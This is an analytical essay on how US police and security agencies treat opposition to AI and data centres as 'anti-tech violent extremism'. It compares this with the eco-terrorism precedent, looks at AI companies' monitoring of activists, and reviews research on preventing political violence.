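In May 2026 *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents in which the FBI, the US Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres discuss "anti-tech violent extremism". Fusion centres are regional offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, the label does not appear in any public FBI or Homeland Security report on domestic extremism, so it seems fairly new.

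The agencies apply it to very different people. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote about the alleged leader of the Zizians, whose associates face charges over several deaths. Several fusion centres tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. The New York bureau also predicted that AI might cause enough chaos over the next five years to fuel large protests, and that some of these could turn into unrest and anti-tech violence.

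### Protest as a warning sign

In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) report on a bulletin they obtained, which Philadelphia's fusion centre sent to other agencies in December 2025. The centre's analysts concluded that violent extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. They relied on news reports and social media posts, including one person's wish to "burn down" data centres, mentions of the war against thinking machines in *Dune*, and a Facebook meme. The analysts admitted that they had no specific information about a plan to attack a data centre in the area.

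They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly, so they were telling police to treat some lawful protest as a possible sign of terrorism.

Officials do have a case for paying attention. Four months after the bulletin, someone shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home and left a note about data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, had found at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI or data centres. Police also need to know when a crowd is coming so they can manage traffic and keep people safe. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

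But the bulletin's indicator is a poor way to find such individuals. PauseAI says Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, never attended its events, so police watching its protests would have missed him. The same indicator could also cover thousands of people who shout at planning meetings and do nothing more.

Fusion centres also have a weak record. A US Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of their reporting on terrorism and said in 2012 that it had found no report that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The Department of Homeland Security called the review out of date and misleading, and fusion centres may have improved since.

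Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that local communities were raising "legitimate, popular political concerns". Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* objects that the label turns complaints about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power into a single obstacle to progress, and calls this a shortcut to silencing critics. The investigative journalist Daniel Boguslaw goes further in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'* (Hedges, 2026), an interview in which he argues that security agencies need new kinds of terrorist threat to sustain themselves. Agencies have an incentive to find threats, but this does not explain why they would choose AI in particular. The attacks explain some of their interest more simply.

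A presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, gives the critics more reason to worry. It tells federal agencies to investigate political violence with a focus on groups linked to views such as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". In a July 2026 Techdirt article, Melinda Haas says the memorandum is the legal instrument driving a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters, though Congress never approved it. Someone who opposes a data centre because it will make a billionaire richer could sound anti-capitalist to an investigator, even if she has never considered damaging property.

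Securitisation means treating a political dispute as a security threat, to be met with policing and surveillance. A security bulletin can change how an officer treats people at the next town hall, even though it does not make anyone a criminal.

### The "eco-terrorism" precedent

American officials have used a similar label before. In 2005 John Lewis, a senior FBI official, told a Senate committee that radical environmentalists and animal rights activists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. He could cite far more crimes than today's analysts can, but most were not terrorism by the usual research definition. In a 2012 study, Jennifer Carson, Gary LaFree and Laura Dugan examined 1,069 crimes committed by such activists between 1970 and 2007 and classified 17% as terrorist.

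In an investigation called Operation Backfire, the FBI arrested members of a cell that had set a series of fires, including one that destroyed buildings at a Colorado ski resort in 1998. An informant had recorded some of them talking about the arsons. In 2007 a judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to between about three and 13 years in prison. For some of them, the judge applied a terrorism provision that allows longer sentences.

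Attacks by the Earth Liberation Front became much rarer after the 2000s. The arrests probably helped, but they cannot fully explain the decline, because this cell had stopped setting fires in 2001, four years before the first arrests.

Government mistakes undermined other prosecutions. In 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which increased penalties for damaging or threatening businesses that use animals. Prosecutors used it in 2009 to charge four Californians over protests that included chanting and chalking slogans outside animal researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the charges the following year because prosecutors had not specified which of the four's actions were criminal. Eric McDavid, an environmentalist whom an FBI informant had befriended, received a sentence of almost 20 years for conspiring to bomb several targets. He left prison in 2015, after nine years,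 when it emerged that the government had failed to give his lawyers documents about the informant.

Surveillance also spread to people who had not planned any violence. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had opened or extended some investigations of activists, including members of Greenpeace, on weak grounds. The FBI had also classified some cases of non-violent civil disobedience as terrorism, which could put a protester on a watch list. The inspector general did not find that agents had targeted people simply for their opinions.

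Private contractors added to the problem. Sledge and Biddle write that Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised in 2010 after the state paid a firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

The precedent supports investigating particular crimes much more than monitoring a movement. The evidence against the arsonists came from someone who had taken part in the fires, so investigators did not need to monitor Greenpeace meetings to get it. There are far fewer attacks today, so a broad label would probably cover an even higher proportion of innocent people.

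### How companies protect themselves

Technology companies have bought more protection for their leaders. The Information's *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash* reports that business is booming for security firms, and Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* finds that protection is becoming a standard part of executives' pay packages. The trend began before the April attack on Sam Altman. Meta spent about $27 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg in 2024.

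Security guards can find it hard to tell a threat from a warning. On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope that had a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by The Currency. Nobody was hurt.

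Monitoring activists might restrict their right to protest, whereas hiring bodyguards does not. In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to keep track of activists. He had found a podcast interview in which one of its security managers said that Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had told Anthropic a protest would start an hour early. Anthropic used the warning to bring an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to move from reacting to events towards "proactive and predictive and preventative" work.

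Boguslaw also found that Anthropic had advertised a job, paying $180,000 to $230,000, for someone to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime and "activism".

The company described its work more narrowly to the *Wall Street Journal* in July. It said it tracked "concerning behavior over time" through a "person-of-interest process", which helped it notice early when someone was becoming more dangerous. It was already tracking several of the people it reported to the police. Anthropic did not reply to Boguslaw's request for comment, but it rejects the allegations, according to the summary of a Turkish news story, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026).

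Boguslaw calls the system "pre-crime", a term from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The term is misleading in the hotel case, where the company only avoided a crowd. His evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests and tracks some individuals, but not that it keeps files on people merely because they oppose AI. Still, Anthropic should explain how it distinguishes activism from terrorism, since it lists them together.

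In a San Francisco case, a man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The man later said he was "just fucking around". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that police neither arrested nor charged him.

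Reporting a man who says he has a rifle and a target is reasonable. Anthropic's refusal to show the police his messages, for which it cited its own policy, is harder to defend. Such a policy can protect users' privacy, but here officers had to rely on the company's account of what the man had said and could not judge his tone for themselves.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for AI companies because they could face serious liability if they failed to report a user and someone died. He also warns that as public hatred of the companies grows, they will feel more pressure to report users who pose no danger. People write to chatbots much as they might in a diary, and some will write angry things about the company that made the chatbot.

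### What activists have done

PauseAI, Stop AI and many prominent people who warn of extinction condemned the attack on Altman's home. Public condemnation is useful, especially from people a potential attacker respects, but it comes after the violence. Before the attack, both groups had told Moreno-Gama that they would ban him for talking about violence.

Research suggests that bans make forums more civil but may make some of the people who leave more toxic. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in 2017 that after Reddit closed two hateful communities, many of their members left the site, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two other communities that moved to independent websites after Reddit acted against them. Fewer people posted on the new sites, but those who moved from one of the communities, a forum for Donald Trump's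 supporters, became more toxic. These studies are only a rough guide because they measured language and the forums were much more hostile than PauseAI's server.

Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos called for a continuing prevention effort, which would go beyond moderation. He did not set out a programme, but research on earlier attackers suggests what one might include.

Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone or almost alone. In about 64% of cases, the person had told friends or family that they intended to commit some kind of terrorist act. In 79%, other people knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology. Friends and fellow activists may therefore hear about a plan before the police do. But the study included only people who had become terrorists, so it cannot show how often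 people say similar things and never act.

This suggests groups should make it easy for members to raise a concern and should decide in advance who will deal with it. A moderator who deletes a disturbing message could also contact the writer privately, ask what they meant and, if they seem unwell, put them in touch with someone who can help. Groups should report specific threats to the police, as Stop AI says happened when it became worried about Sam Kirchner.

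Volunteers may find this hard because they have little training in judging danger, and a member who thinks his friends might report him may stop confiding in them. Police monitoring makes this worse, because activists who think an agency suspects their whole movement will hesitate to contact it about one frightening member.

### Police the few or listen to the many?

One approach to prevention is to find and stop the few people who plan violence, and another is to give the many people with complaints a lawful way to get something done. In their June 2026 articles, Mauro Lubrano and Jordyn Abrams both want to combine the two, but they differ in emphasis.

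Lubrano proposes collecting better data on attacks, protecting people at risk, ensuring that power and computer systems can keep working after sabotage, and breaking up violent networks while engaging with peaceful critics. He warns that treating opposition to technology as a security threat helps the most radical factions by appearing to confirm what they say.

Lubrano's proposals could conflict in practice. To protect technology executives and researchers, he wants companies, universities and government agencies to share intelligence. A company's part in this might look roughly like Anthropic's monitoring, which has already given critics a reason to feel that the industry regards them as enemies. He would need strict limits on what companies collect to keep his third proposal from undermining his fourth.

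Abrams puts more weight on democratic reform. She wants intelligence agencies to look only for real signs of violent intent, and governments to respond to public concerns and separate themselves from the technology elite. She thinks temporarily halting data centre construction, as New York has done, may ease some of the pressure that leads to violence. She also welcomes a new executive order on AI and a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives.

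Abrams cites polls suggesting that many Americans doubt their government would respond. In 2025, only 17% trusted it to do what is right always or most of the time, and 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. An Anthropic survey found that 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. A public hearing may do little for people who think officials have already made up their minds.

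The best evidence on repression and concessions comes from armed conflicts. In 2009 Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a significant fall in the risk of new attacks. Overall, the results fitted backlash better than deterrence.

Dugan and Erica Chenoweth compared repression with concessions in a 2012 study of how Israel treated Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Repressive acts were either unrelated to later terrorism or followed by more of it. Conciliatory acts were generally followed by less terrorism, though this varied by period.

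Cause and effect are hard to separate because governments choose when to repress and when to make concessions, and may crack down because they expect more attacks. The people in both studies lived with soldiers on their streets, and the violence came largely from organisations with many members. Someone who acts alone because he expects human extinction may not care whether the police treat protesters gently.

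Research on repression of ordinary protest is just as mixed. The political scientist Christian Davenport concluded in a 2007 review that studies had found almost every possible effect on dissent, including increases, decreases and no change. But a government can do harm even if nobody becomes violent. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in 2013. If fear of being watched caused that fall, it will probably keep some people away from public meetings too.

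Programmes to prevent radicalisation have been running for two decades, but there is little evidence that they work. In 2020 Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues looked for rigorous studies of police programmes that try to reduce violent extremism by building connections with communities. They found only one study that met their standards, which was not enough to draw a conclusion.

In the year to March 2024, teachers, police and others referred 6,922 people to Britain's Prevent programme, and officials accepted 512 (about 7%) for specialist support. Some referrals will have been unnecessary, but officials can also turn away someone dangerous. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, had been referred three times. Officials closed his case each time, partly because they were looking for an ideology and he didn't have a clear one. Officials who looked only for "anti-tech"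 beliefs could make the same mistake.

Researchers could test Abrams's idea about moratoriums by comparing places that narrowly approved data centres with places that narrowly rejected them, counting threats against officials in the few years after each decision. Threats are rare, so researchers would need records from many counties. Attacks are even rarer, so even a good policy might not reduce them measurably.

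A moratorium would also address only some of the complaints. It may satisfy a farmer worried about her well, but it would not reassure someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, especially if the company builds in another state. Lawful ways to address that person's fear might include independent safety tests, protection for employees who report dangers, or talks on an international treaty. Nobody has tested whether any of these would make people who fear extinction less willing to consider violence.

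Some officials may worry that making concessions after an attack would reward the attacker. They can reduce this risk by responding openly to peaceful campaigners early on, before anyone can credit violence with the result. New York's moratorium is a good example, because its supporters cited electricity bills and the environment. Refusing a reasonable request because a violent person also made it would let that person determine policy for everyone else.
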